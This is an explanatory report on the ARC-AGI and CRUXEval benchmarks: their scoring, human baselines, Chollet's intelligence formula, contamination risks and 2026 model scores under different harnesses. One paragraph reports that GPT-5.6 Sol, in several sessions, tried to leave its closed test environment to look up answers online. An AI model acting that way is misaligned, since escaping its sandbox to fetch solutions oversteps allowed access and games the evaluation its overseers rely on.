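| 3 | 30 | 40 | 0.56 | 0.56 | 1.69 |
| 4 | 25 | 50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 1.00 |
| 5 | 40 | 32 | 1.56 | 1.15 | 5.75 |
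| 6 | 60 | Not completed | – | 0 | 0 |

The last column adds up to 11.59 and the weights add up to 21, so the game score is 55.2%. This is below the ceiling for five completed levels, which is 15/21, or 71.4%. If the system had reached the maximum of 1.15 on all five levels, its weighted average would have been 82.1%, and the ceiling would have reduced it to 71.4%. Only a system that completes every level can score 100% on a game.

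The equation in *ARC-AGI-3* instead limits *h*/*a* to 1.15 before squaring it, which would allow a level score of 1.32 and give the invented game 60.1%. The equation is probably a mistake, because the same paper describes level scores as running from 0% to 115%, and ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology* also gives 1.15 as the maximum level score.

Squaring heavily penalises wasted actions. A system that takes twice as many actions as the baseline gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. To save money, the organisers stop a system once it has used five times the human median number of actions on a level. They consider the effect negligible, since finishing at that point would score only about 4%. However, the levels come in a fixed order, so a system stopped on one level also scores nothing on later levels.

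Two scoring rules changed soon after launch. Originally, the baseline was the second-best of ten first-time players, as The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* describes, and no level could earn more than 100%. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* gives two reasons for the changes. On at least one level, an early choice made without enough information could put the shortest solution out of reach, so a lucky player could set a baseline that skill alone could not match. Also, a player who easily beat the baseline on every level but one would still score below 100%. The baseline is now the median player among those who completed the level, or the slower of the two middle players if there is an even number. Together, the changes raised scores by about half a percentage point.

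Only actions in the game count toward the score. A model can reason for any length of time between moves, and ARC Prize reports the cost of a run separately. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 are therefore not comparable with scores on the first two versions. A score of 50% on ARC-AGI-2 means the solver got about half the grids right, but a system could score 50% on ARC-AGI-3 by completing every level of every game with about 41% more actions than the baseline.

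### Public, semi-private and private sets

| Version | Public | Semi-private | Private |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 400 training and 400 evaluation tasks | 100 tasks | 100 tasks |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 1,000 training and 120 evaluation tasks | 120 tasks | 120 tasks |
| ARC-AGI-3 | 25 demonstration games | 55 games | 55 games |

Anyone can use the public tasks, and researchers often report scores on them. For ARC-AGI-3, the foundation does not consider such scores evidence of progress towards general intelligence. To show why, it released a program that scores 100% on all 25 public games by replaying human solutions.

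The official leaderboard shows how commercial models do on the semi-private set. To reduce the risk of a leak, ARC Prize requires the companies to agree not to keep the tasks. It tests only models from companies whose model services earn more than $10 million a month, reasoning that such companies have commercial reasons not to tailor a model to one benchmark. On the first two versions, models answer without tools such as code execution or web search. On ARC-AGI-3, ARC Prize uses two harnesses, and a model's score can depend heavily on which one is used.

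Scores on the private set determine the ranking in the annual competition, which runs on the data science platform Kaggle. Under the 2025 rules for ARC-AGI-2, each entry had up to 12 hours on four graphics processors, without internet access, to attempt the 120 semi-private and 120 private tasks in a single run. Entrants saw only their semi-private scores until the competition ended.

This arrangement avoids a problem with the first version, whose competitions reused the same 100 private tasks and gave entrants scores on them along the way. Chollet and colleagues estimate that entrants received about 10,000 scores over the years. Entrants learned very little from each score, but they could adjust their programs, see whether the score rose, and gradually tune the programs to those 100 tasks.

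In principle, a large gap between public and hidden scores is a sign that a system has been fitted to the public tasks. ARC Prize therefore accepts an outside team's result on ARC-AGI-2 only if the two scores are within three points. For ARC-AGI-3, it allows a gap of 15 points, and its documents are inconsistent about which set is harder. *ARC-AGI-3* describes the public games as easier than the hidden ones, but ARC Prize's testing policy, as of November 2026, describes them as harder than the semi-private games.

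### What "humans solve 100%" means

ARC Prize often describes its tasks as 100% solvable by humans. The 100% combines the results of groups of people who each solved some of the tasks, and individuals score much lower.

The largest set of human data on ARC-AGI-1 comes from *H-ARC* (2024), a study in which 784 paid online participants attempted the training tasks and 948 attempted the public evaluation tasks. On average, 10 to 12 people tried each task. According to *ARC-AGI-2 human baseline surpassed*, a post on the forum LessWrong, participants averaged 76% on the training tasks and 64% on the evaluation tasks. For 99% of the evaluation tasks, at least one participant found the solution. The study counted only the first test grid of each task.

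For ARC-AGI-2, the organisers tested people in person between November 2024 and May 2025. Participants were paid $115 to $150 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each correct task. The 407 participants made 13,405 attempts at 1,848 test grids, and 62% succeeded. Looking at a task for more than five seconds counted as an attempt. Occupation, programming skill and experience with mathematics or puzzles had no clear relationship with performance.

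The organisers then kept only candidate tasks on which at least two people, working independently, had solved at least one test grid within two attempts. After this and later checks, at least two people had solved each task in the three evaluation sets. The 100% figure is therefore partly a result of this selection.

This standard is also easy to meet. On average, about nine or ten people attempted each task, according to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-2 Technical Report*. If ten people each had a 30% chance of solving a task, the chance that at least two would solve it would be 85%.

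On the remaining tasks, people solved 66% of the test grids they attempted, or 75% when averaged by task. A model that scores 70% has therefore done about as well as an average tester, though it would look far behind if compared with the panel figure of 100%. The 2025 launch announcement gave 60% for the average person, before the organisers had finished testing. The testers were paid volunteers, not a random sample of the population, so the rate for people in general could differ.

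The organisers tested ARC-AGI-3 in a similar way, at a centre in San Francisco. They recorded 2,893 attempts by 486 people at 414 candidate games. About ten people tried each game, with one attempt each and a limit of 30 minutes. A game qualified only if at least two of them completed every level. The organisers excluded the sessions of a few people who rushed through the games with little effort.

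ARC Prize has published results from 342 attempts at the 25 public games. Players completed the whole game in 145 of them, or 42%. Completion rates varied widely between games. All ten players completed r11l, but only 2 of 14 completed bp35 and 2 of 12 completed sp80. Many of the players who did not finish got close. For example, four of the 12 who did not complete bp35 got through eight of its nine levels.

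The human baseline for each level includes only people who completed it. A model that scores 100% has therefore completed every level and generally matched the median of the people who also completed it. As a game gets harder, fewer people complete each level, and those who do are probably the better players. Only two people completed the last level of bp35.

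## Why would a high score show reasoning and not memory?

Scores on CRUXEval and ARC-AGI count right answers, regardless of how the solver reached them. To claim that a high score shows reasoning, the tests' designers must also argue that the solver was very unlikely to get those answers any other way. Chollet argued this at length for ARC, and Gu and colleagues argued it more briefly for CRUXEval.

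### Chollet's argument

Chollet's argument has four steps:

1. A system can reach high skill at a known task through built-in knowledge or large amounts of training data, without being good at learning anything else.
2. A test of intelligence should therefore measure how efficiently a system learns new tasks, given what it already knows.
3. Nobody can prepare for ARC's test tasks, because each has its own rule, the organisers keep them secret, and they require only core knowledge.
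4. A system that solves them must therefore have worked out the rules from the examples. That takes fluid intelligence, the ability to solve new problems without relying on acquired knowledge.

Chollet imagines a system that stores every situation it has met along with the right action. In a new situation, it finds the most similar stored one and takes the same action. With unlimited data, this system could play any video game well, because every new situation would be close to a stored one, but the extra data would not make it any better at generalising.

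Chollet's example is OpenAI Five, which beat top human players at the video game Dota 2 after training on 45,000 years of play. When OpenAI let the public play against it, players below champion level found ways to beat it reliably within days.

Developers can also build skill into the harness around a model. The ARC Prize Foundation hired researchers to build harnesses around three of ARC-AGI-3's public games and then tried them on the other public games. *ARC-AGI-3* reports that Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored 0.0% on a variant of one game without a harness and 97.1% with one of these harnesses. On another game it scored 0.0% with or without the harness. The gain on the first game came largely from strategies that people had written.

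The second step is to define intelligence as efficient learning, a definition Chollet presents as useful but not the only valid one. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a manifestation of intelligence but doubts that it covers everything we intuitively mean by the word. If that doubt is right, efficient learning is still worth measuring, but a high score would show only one part of intelligence.

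### The formula

Chollet turns the definition into a formula for the intelligence *I* of a system:

```text
I = average, over all tasks T in the scope, of

      ω · θ · Σ prob(C) · GD / (P + E)
```

The sum covers every course of learning *C* that brings the system up to the required skill.

| Symbol | Meaning | How ARC-AGI-1 and 2 treat it |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The set of tasks on which to compare systems | Grid puzzles that need only core knowledge |
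| *θ* | The level of skill that counts as solving the task | The organisers measure whether the output grids are right |
| *ω* | The value of solving the task | Equal for all tasks |
| *C*, prob(*C*) | A course of learning (the situations, responses and feedback a system goes through) and its probability | Every solver gets the same few examples |
| *GD* | Generalisation difficulty, or how far the solution goes beyond what the training examples and the system's starting knowledge supply | Nobody measures it |
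| *P* | Priors, or how much of the solution the system already contains | The designers assume core knowledge |
| *E* | Experience, or how much relevant new information the system receives while learning | The designers limit the examples, but nobody measures *E* |

To define the last three terms, Chollet uses algorithmic complexity. *H*(*x*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *x*, and *H*(*x* | *y*) is the length of the shortest program that produces *x* when it can use *y* for free. Let *S* be the shortest program that solves the task, and *F* the shortest program that gets all the training examples right. Then:

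```text
P  = (H(S) − H(S | system at the start)) / H(S)

E  = Σ (H(S | system now) − H(S | system now, new data)) / H(S)
     with one term for each step of learning

GD = H(S | system at the start, F) / H(S)
```

The table below compares three invented systems that all solve the same task. The shortest solution is 100 bits long.

| System | *P* | *E* | *GD* | *GD* / (*P* + *E*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
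| Starts with 40 bits and learns the other 60 from the examples straight away | 0.40 | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Starts with the same 40 bits but has to see the other information twice | 0.40 | 1.20 | 0.30 | 0.19 |
| Has practised on thousands of similar tasks and starts with 95 bits | 0.95 | 0.05 | 0.03 | 0.03 |

The system that practised gets a tenth of the fast learner's credit for equally good answers. All three would get the same ARC score.

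Generalisation difficulty is zero when the shortest rule that fits the examples also solves the task, and such a task adds nothing to *I*. Chollet gives the example of labelled points on a line, where −0.75 is "false" and 0.15 is "true". One of the shortest rules that fits both is "true if above zero", but it fails if the next point is −0.1 and its label is "true". A longer program that stores both points and copies the label of the nearer one succeeds, because −0.1 is 0.25 away from the "true" point and 0.65 away from the "false" one.

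Some ARC tasks may be solvable by finding a short description that fits the examples. CompressARC, which Chollet and colleagues describe, is a network with only 76,000 parameters and no pretraining. It searches for a short description of each puzzle and solves 20% of the ARC-AGI-1 evaluation tasks. This evidence is only suggestive, because what counts as short depends on the network's design. Still, Chollet had not expected the simplest program that fits the examples to generalise well.

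### What an ARC score leaves out

An ARC score measures skill. It is evidence of efficient learning only if the solver had little relevant prior knowledge and the tasks were unlike anything it had seen before. The scoring does not check either condition.

In the formula, *P* includes everything a language model learned before seeing a puzzle, so practice on similar puzzles raises *P* and lowers the ratio. *PotARCin* treats only the examples within a puzzle as experience and the inferred rule as the skill. On that reading, ARC holds experience roughly constant, but earlier practice still lowers the ratio.

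Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because no general method can find the shortest program that produces a given result, but researchers can look for substitutes. *A Neural Affinity Framework for Abstract Reasoning* (2025) uses a generator of extra ARC examples to give a model the necessary priors, a classification of the tasks to study generalisation difficulty, and fine-tuning experiments to measure how efficiently the model acquires skill.

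ARC-AGI-3 comes closer to the definition because it counts actions, including those a player spends finding out how a game works. Chollet proposed a similar test in 2019, in which the solver keeps requesting new inputs and receiving feedback until it is reliably right, and scores better the fewer rounds it needs. But an action count leaves out any practice the player had on similar games beforehand.

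### Can developers prepare for ARC?

Chollet had seen developers beat human intelligence tests by solving the published questions themselves and writing the solutions into a program. A secret test set prevents this, and is meant to measure what he calls developer-aware generalisation, the ability to handle situations that neither the system nor its developer has met before.

ARC-AGI's other design choices serve the same purpose. The puzzles need no facts or language, so a system that has stored many facts should gain little from them. The puzzles are made by hand, so there is no generating program for developers to work out. Each puzzle also has too few examples for a system to learn the rule by statistical pattern-matching.

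ARC tasks have also turned out to be easier to generate artificially than Chollet believed. *ARC-AGI-3* describes a simple method in which a developer asks a model to invent and solve puzzles, checks the solutions with a program, and trains the model on the reasoning that worked. Repeating this can produce millions of puzzles. With enough of them, a hidden puzzle will usually be close to one the model has practised on, as in Chollet's example of the system that looks up the nearest stored situation.

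Chollet and colleagues believe this has happened with the first two versions. How much it matters depends on how different the hidden puzzles are from the practice puzzles. A model that combines familiar operations in an unfamiliar way is still adapting to something new, though less than Chollet intended.

Chollet and colleagues report that developers scaled up base language models by a factor of more than 10,000 between 2020 and early 2024, yet the best ARC-AGI-1 score was still only about 34%. If ordinary text had contained the answers, scores should have risen much further. This is good evidence for the designers' view that training on ordinary text does not prepare a model for ARC, but it doesn't show whether training on ARC-style puzzles would.

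The designers have responded by making the hidden ARC-AGI-3 games unlike the public ones and releasing far fewer public games. They also distinguish two kinds of overfitting, or fitting a system too closely to a test. Task-specific overfitting involves the games in the test itself, while domain-specific overfitting involves similar games or strategies written for the format. The official leaderboard is meant to show only systems that nobody has specially prepared. The organisers can leave out a harness they know about, but they cannot directly see what a company used to train its model. A hidden game may also resemble one that a developer has generated, even if it is unlike the public games.

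### Does solving ARC puzzles require fluid intelligence?

Even if nobody could prepare, a solver might succeed without the ability Chollet has in mind. Brute-force search solved many of the tasks in the first version of ARC-AGI. In *Truly Assessing Fluid Intelligence of Large Language Models through Dynamic Reasoning Evaluation*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2025) add that a benchmark with one puzzle per rule cannot show whether a model understood the rule or exploited a superficial cue.

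Yang and colleagues' benchmark, DRE-Bench, therefore has 36 tasks with many variants each, more than 3,000 cases in total. In one task, an object moves by 1 to 30 cells. They argue that a model has mastered a rule only if its accuracy holds up as the variants get harder. This is a reasonable check, though a solver who understands a rule can still slip when there are more steps. The method also has a problem that Chollet warned about. Because a program generates the variants, a developer could produce unlimited practice material in the same way.

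Arkoudas and Batzoglou (2026), in *Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism*, question whether ARC measures fluid intelligence. They know of no evidence that ARC scores correlate with established measures of it. There is such evidence for Raven's Progressive Matrices, a similar-looking test in which people complete patterns of shapes, but ARC could involve different abilities because solvers have to construct the answer instead of choosing one and search through more possibilities. They also point out that ARC covers only the inductive part of fluid reasoning, which psychologists divide into deductive, quantitative and inductive parts. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) raises the related concern that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

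A low score may understate a model's reasoning if the model misreads the puzzle. People easily group touching cells into objects, but Arkoudas and Batzoglou cite a 2026 study by Wang and colleagues, who attributed about 80% of model failures on ARC tasks to errors in perceiving the grid. Scores rose significantly when a stronger vision model described the grids to the same reasoning model. *ARC-AGI-3* disputes this explanation for its games, because Claude Opus 4.6 could hardly have scored 97.1% on one of them with a harness if it had been unable to read the screen. That is a fair reply for that game, but it doesn't settle the question for the others.

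Arkoudas and Batzoglou also think a high score may overstate reasoning. Many of the best ARC systems write candidate programs in Python or a special-purpose language, and language models have been trained on enormous amounts of Python. Chollet suggested that a solver might search for programs, so he would not consider this cheating. But he wanted the building blocks of those programs to express core knowledge, and he recommended comparing only systems with similar priors, which people and language models do not have.

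Chollet anticipated several of these objections in 2019. He called his claims about what solving ARC would mean highly speculative and compared them with the failed hope that progress in chess would lead to broad cognitive abilities.

| Weakness he listed in 2019 | What has happened since |
|---|---|
| He had no measure of generalisation difficulty | Organisers have tested difficulty for people but have not measured the term in the formula |
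| Nobody had shown that scores predict other abilities | Arkoudas and Batzoglou still knew of no evidence in 2026 |
| The 1,000 tasks might overlap | Reviewers of ARC-AGI-2 looked for pairs of tasks that one program could solve |
| Tasks were right or wrong, with little interaction | ARC-AGI-3 uses games and counts actions |
| The tasks might not capture people's innate knowledge | The question is still open |

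### The argument for CRUXEval

Gu and colleagues make a more limited claim, that a good code model should be able to follow simple programs. Their design supports it in three ways:

1. The functions are a random sample of code that a language model had just written, so no textbook or website was likely to contain the answers.
2. Each step of a program has one correct result, so researchers can see exactly where a model's reasoning goes wrong.
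3. The functions are short and need little arithmetic or memory, so a failure suggests that the model does not understand the code.

Gu and colleagues originally used this argument to interpret low scores. Reading a high score as evidence of reasoning depends more on the model having had nothing to recall. That is now less certain, because the functions and their answers have been public since 2024 and a later model may have trained on them.

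Anyone can also use CRUXEval's published recipe to generate new functions. By Chollet's standards this is a serious flaw, because he wanted benchmarks to avoid tasks for which developers can generate data at will. It matters less for CRUXEval, which tests a skill that people also learn by practice.

The narrow range of the functions limits the conclusion more. Of the 102,000 candidate functions, 46% came from prompts about strings, 27% about dictionaries and 27% about lists. Gu and colleagues leave recursive functions, combinations of two functions, and longer code to future work. So a high score is good evidence that a model can follow short programs built on Python's common methods, but weaker evidence that it understands code in general.

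The second point is true of programs, but CRUXEval marks only the final answer, not the steps. Arkoudas and Batzoglou object to any benchmark that does this, because a model can get full credit for faulty reasoning. They cite a study of 455 problems shortlisted for the International Mathematical Olympiad. Among solutions with the right final answer, only 12.5% of those from OpenAI's o1 and 14.3% of those from o3-mini were correct throughout. Those models are now old, and Olympiad problems are far harder than CRUXEval's. Faulty reasoning is also unlikely to produce a particular string such as "llaallaakk", though it is more likely to give the right answer for functions that return only "True" or "False".

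### Failures that come from the format

One problem with the third point, that failure shows a lack of understanding, is that language models process text as tokens, which often contain several characters. A model therefore does not directly receive the individual letters that a string function manipulates. Gu and colleagues suspected that this partly explained GPT-4's failures on six simple string tasks.

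*Debugging code world models* (2026) tested CWM, a model trained on records of running Python programs. CWM scored 85.0% on output prediction. The correct output was a string in 46% of all problems but in 73% of those CWM failed, not counting answers that ran out of space. *What I cannot execute, I do not understand* (2025) found that models often failed to find positions within a string and to perform basic string operations. The paper suggests that CRUXEval's strings may be unlike those in the models' training data.

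When a model predicts the wrong output for a program with a hard-to-read string, it may have understood the program's logic. The error still counts, because a programmer needs the right output. The possibility that the model misread the string applies only to failures, so it gives no reason to doubt a model's correct answers.

A model that can run code does not have to reason about it. Gu and colleagues acknowledged this but argued that a good code model should still understand code as a strong programmer does. In a pilot study for *Codoku* (2026), a newer benchmark of program reasoning, the model GLM 5.2 worked inside a coding agent called OpenCode and solved all 1,600 CRUXEval problems, each within five minutes. An agent of this kind can execute the function, so its perfect score is weak evidence of reasoning. *Evaluating Exact Output and Checkpoint-State Prediction in Real Programs* (2026)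 therefore turns off tools, retrieval and code execution when it tests whether models can predict what a program does.

### Observations that would separate the explanations

A model could get a high score without tools by recalling answers, by using a skill limited to one kind of problem, or by reasoning in a way that carries over to new kinds. These explanations predict different results in further tests.

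| Test | Recalled answers | Skill limited to one kind of problem | Reasoning that carries over |
|---|---|---|---|
| New problems of the same kind, written after training ended | Score collapses | Score holds | Score holds |
| Small changes that alter the right answer | Old answers often reappear | Score mostly holds | Score mostly holds |
| Operations or rules unlike those in training | Score collapses | Score falls a lot | Score falls only a little |
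| Further training on similar problems | Little gain, unless the test problems are included | Large gain before the skill is mastered | Small gain |
| A request to state the rule or the steps | Answer is often wrong or does not fit the problem | Answer is right for familiar problems | Answer is right and works on new inputs |

Researchers can also present the same problem in another form, for example by listing a string's characters separately or describing the objects in a grid. If a model fails the original but solves the new version, the original format probably caused the failure.

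CRUXEval is mainly meant to measure whether a model can reliably trace programs, so its most important results are those on new problems and slightly changed versions of existing ones. ARC-AGI also needs a test with unfamiliar rules, which is harder to run because someone has to decide which rules are unfamiliar without knowing everything the model has trained on.

Chollet suggested one way to separate reasoning from memory. Developers train a system on a known game, and an independent referee then writes related games with different rules, which the developers never see. The score depends on how much experience the system needs to reach a set level of skill in each new game. As a simpler and weaker version, he proposed training a system on 16 Dota 2 characters and measuring how quickly it masters new ones. He noted that a strong human player can play a new character well on the first try.

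## How high do models score now, and how much does the test set-up matter?

The best language models of late 2026 get nearly every problem right on both tests, but scores also depend on the set-up. The set-up choice that matters most on CRUXEval is whether the model can run the code, while scores on ARC-AGI-3 depend on how much of its own earlier reasoning the model can still access.

### CRUXEval scores since 2024

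The table shows output prediction scores for models that could not run the code.

| Published | Model | Score |
|---|---|---|
| January 2024 | GPT-4, with chain of thought | 81.9% |
| 2024 | Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 69.4% |
| 2026 | CWM | 85.0% |
| 2026 | Nemotron 14B, an open model from NVIDIA | 67.3% |
| 2026 | GPT-5 Nano | 96.8% |
| 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro | 99.1% |
| 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 99.1% |

The last four scores come from *How Robustly do LLMs Understand Execution Semantics?* (Spiess, Devanbu and Barr, 2026). The study used CRUXEval's original prompt, left the commercial models on their default settings, and tested 684 of the 800 functions. It dropped the other 116 because a separate experiment needed ten further inputs for every function. Dropping them probably made little difference, since GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro both scored 99.2% on the original programs in another part of the study.

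GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro each got about six of the 684 problems wrong. At scores this high, the choice of functions alone produces a standard deviation of about 0.4 points (√(0.99 × 0.01/684)), so the test can no longer rank the strongest models. Even GPT-5 Nano, a small and cheap model, is within three points of them. But GPT-5.2's score fell to about 80% when Spiess and colleagues gave it new inputs for the same functions.

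### When the model can run the code

A model with a Python interpreter can do output prediction by running the function on the given input and copying the result. Input prediction takes a little more work because running the function only tests a guess, but a program can test thousands of guesses in a loop. For the `rstrip` function, it could keep adding letters to the end of "xxxxaa" until the function returned "xxxxaa".

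GLM 5.2's perfect score on the 1,600 CRUXEval problems is hard to interpret because the model worked inside a coding agent. A model that traces programs perfectly would get this score, but so might one that can run programs and cannot trace them at all.

*Codoku* tries to restore the need for reasoning by giving the agent programs that cannot run until it fills in their missing parts. In a toy example, a function starts with a = 10 and b = 20 and must return 1050, calculated as a + 2b + c. The solver has to place one 500 and two 0s in the gaps and choose which variable to add each number to. Adding the 500 to b gives 10 + 2 × 520 + 0 = 1050, while adding it to a or c gives only 550. The complete puzzle has 16,200 possible fillings, of which six are correct. A computer could check them all, but even the small puzzles in the real benchmark have around 10⁷² possible fillings.

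Five models attempted 300 of these puzzles with full use of tools and limits of an hour and $15 per puzzle. Claude Opus 5 solved 63%, GPT-5.6 Sol 58% and GLM 5.3, a newer relative of GLM 5.2, 28%. The puzzles are much longer than CRUXEval's functions, so the lower scores don't come only from the missing parts. Tools still helped, as some agents wrote search scripts or passed part of the problem to a constraint solver, a program that finds values satisfying a set of conditions. *Codoku* therefore measures how well a model reasons about programs when it has tools, while CRUXEval is informative only about a model without them.

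### ARC-AGI scores since 2024

In December 2024, OpenAI's o3 scored 75.7% on the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-1, and 87.5% with about 172 times as much computation, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024). A year later, ARC Prize listed Claude Opus 4.5 as the best commercial model on ARC-AGI-2, at 37.6%. When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, every leading model scored below 1% on it (Buntz, 2026).

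The first three rows of the table show these early leaders, each on only one version. The other rows are selected from ARC Prize's *Results*, which lists verified scores up to 20 November 2026.

| Date | Model | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | OpenAI o3 | 75.7% | | |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | | 37.6% | |
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | | | 0.5% |
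| 9 July 2026 | GPT-5.6 | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.78% |
| 24 July 2026 | Claude Opus 5 | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.16% |
| 2 September 2026 | GPT-6 | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| 28 September 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 96.5% | 83.9% | 72.44% |
| 17 October 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 94.5% | 78.1% | 5.81% |
| 9 November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.72% |
| 10 November 2026 | Gemini 4 Carbon | 98.5% | 94.2% | 99.09% |
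| 17 November 2026 | GPT-6.2 | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100.00% |

The best score on ARC-AGI-3 went from 0.5% to 99.95% in under six months, and nearly all of the rise came between July and September. In the spring, GPT-5.5 scored 0.43% and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 0.18%, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3*.

Ten models on ARC Prize's list score exactly 98.5% on ARC-AGI-1, the highest score listed for that test. They may all be failing the same one or two test grids, perhaps because a task is ambiguous or contains a mistake. Nobody outside ARC Prize can check this, because the tasks are hidden.

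ARC-AGI-1 also separates weaker models poorly. Claude Sonnet 5.5 is only two points ahead of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash there, but 67 points ahead on ARC-AGI-3. Some of the larger gap could come from the harness, because the list gives one ARC-AGI-3 score per model and doesn't show which harness produced it.

The test set-up matters a great deal for GPT-6. Its 99.95% matches a run of GPT-6 Astra, the strongest model in that family, with a harness called the Provider Adapter. With ARC Prize's Standard harness, the same model scored 62.7%. GPT-6.2's 100% and Claude Fable 5.2's 97.72% are therefore not comparable with that 62.7%, or with the July scores of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5, which also came from the Standard harness.

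### What each harness keeps between moves

On every move in ARC-AGI-3, the harness sends the model a request with the current screen and a record of the game so far. The model reasons privately, then replies with an action and any notes. The harness carries out the action and collects the new screen. The two harnesses differ in what they put into the next request.

The Standard harness works as follows, according to OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026):

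1. It sends back the earlier screens and actions, along with the notes the model wrote beside them.
2. It discards the model's private reasoning after each action.
3. When the record exceeds 175,000 characters, it drops the oldest messages.

The Provider Adapter uses features of the model company's own service:

1. It sends back the earlier screens, actions and notes.
2. It also returns the model's private reasoning, in a form that the harness passes along without being able to read it.
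3. When the conversation gets too long, the company's service replaces the older part with a summary, a step called compaction.

Suppose the model works out on its tenth move that a guard always turns right at a wall. With the Standard harness, the model keeps this discovery only if it writes it in its notes. Otherwise it has to work it out again from the earlier screens, while those are still in the record. The record's 175,000 characters hold at most about 42 screens of 4,096 cells each, and a game has at least six levels. With the Provider Adapter, the model still has the reasoning that led to the discovery, or a summary of it.

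Around the time ARC Prize tested Claude Opus 4.8, it reworded the Standard harness's prompt to invite the model to carry information forward, according to its *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3*. A model that had previously written only an action might now leave itself useful notes.

### OpenAI's experiment with GPT-5.6 Sol

GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8% on the semi-private games. After examining some of its attempts, OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the model spent a long time on each action and made little progress. OpenAI attributed much of this to the harness, which made the model reinterpret the game from scratch on every move.

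The company then reran the 25 public games with retained reasoning and compaction. The score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much text. With its reasoning retained, it reasoned less before each action and followed more coherent strategies. GPT-5.6 Sol completed all six levels of one game in which no leading model had got past the first level with the official harness.

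OpenAI presented the result as better than Claude Opus 5's 30.2%, but the two scores come from different games. Claude Opus 5 was scored on the semi-private set, where GPT-5.6 Sol had scored lower than on the public set with the same harness. Claude Opus 5 might also have scored higher if it had kept its reasoning. The experiment is much better evidence about the harness than about which model is stronger, because it compares the same model on the same games.

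OpenAI also estimated from the published game logs that the average human tester would score 48%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored somewhat below that, even with the better settings.

### Harnesses that add tools or strategies

The Provider Adapter gives the model access to its earlier thinking. Other harnesses add tools, or methods that people devised for the games, so their scores need to be interpreted differently.

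The harness described earlier supplied strategies that people had written. It raised Claude Opus 4.6 from 0.0% to 97.1% on one game but left it at 0.0% on another, bp35. Few human testers completed bp35, so that game may have been too hard for the model.

Zeng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, designed a more general harness. It has the model write the game's rules as a program, check the program's predictions against what has happened, and use the program to plan. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 95.35% with this harness, and a combination of Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Fable 5 scored about 99%.

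Both scores benefit from reruns. When a game's score was below 80, Zeng and colleagues ran it again with a stronger model, or with the same model reasoning for longer, and kept the better result. Players in the official test don't get a second run.

A simpler set-up did nearly as well. *Opus 5通关ARC-AGI-3！Harness正在变成捆住模型的绳子* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网, describes how the developer Jeremy Berman put Claude Opus 5 in an ordinary coding environment with a command for making moves, a log of the game and no instructions specific to ARC. The model scored 96.2% on the public games. Its official score, on the semi-private set, is 30.2%. It wrote 269 programs while playing and built working simulators for nine of the games.

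An agent with tools can simply run the function it is given on CRUXEval, but on ARC-AGI-3 it does not have the game's code, so it must work out the rules before it can write a simulator. It then relies on the simulator for much of the remembering and planning. Berman's result shows that Claude Opus 5 could infer the rules of these games, but is weaker evidence of whether it could plan many moves ahead without a computer.

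Berman tried GPT-5.6 Sol in the same set-up, and it scored 73.7% with about three times as many actions. In 7 of its 25 sessions, the model tried to leave its closed environment and look for answers online. The attempts failed because the environment had no internet connection. A test that gives models tools therefore has to block access to published solutions.

The makers of Strands Agents, a toolkit for building AI agents, report an even higher score in *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3*. They used the same minimal harness that developers build into their products. Scores on the public games are weaker evidence than official scores, for the reasons given earlier, but Berman's result shows that Claude Opus 5 can score far above its official 30.2% with more support.

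### Reasoning effort and cost

Many models have a reasoning effort setting, which controls how much they reason before they answer. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra at several settings with both harnesses. The costs below are for all 55 semi-private games.

| Reasoning effort | Standard: score | Standard: cost | Provider Adapter: score | Provider Adapter: cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
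| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With the Standard harness, more reasoning raised GPT-6 Astra's score by 24 points and cut the cost almost in half. More reasoning usually costs more, but each action requires another request to the model, and it needed fewer actions when it reasoned more. With the Provider Adapter, the score barely changed. The highest score came at the "high" setting, but a 1.5-point difference between single runs on 55 games may be due to chance.

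The Provider Adapter was cheaper than the Standard harness at every setting in the table. At their best scores, the Provider Adapter cost about $340 per game and the Standard harness about $470. When the model solved the same game at the same setting with both harnesses, the Provider Adapter used 49% fewer tokens and was about 3.7 times as fast (Constantin, 2026, *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*).

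The earlier versions cost far less to run, because a puzzle needs only one or two answers. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 37.6% on ARC-AGI-2 at $2.20 per task. A system from the company Poetiq, which repeatedly refined its answers, reached 54% at $30 per task. The winner of the 2025 competition, working within strict computing limits, scored 24% on the private set at $0.20 per task. Ranking the three systems by score alone ignores these differences in cost, and so leaves out much of what ARC Prize wants to measure.

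Extra computation has usually produced smaller and smaller gains in score. For o3, 172 times as much computation added about 12 points on ARC-AGI-1. ARC Prize notes on its *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* that scores commonly level off as models reason for longer.

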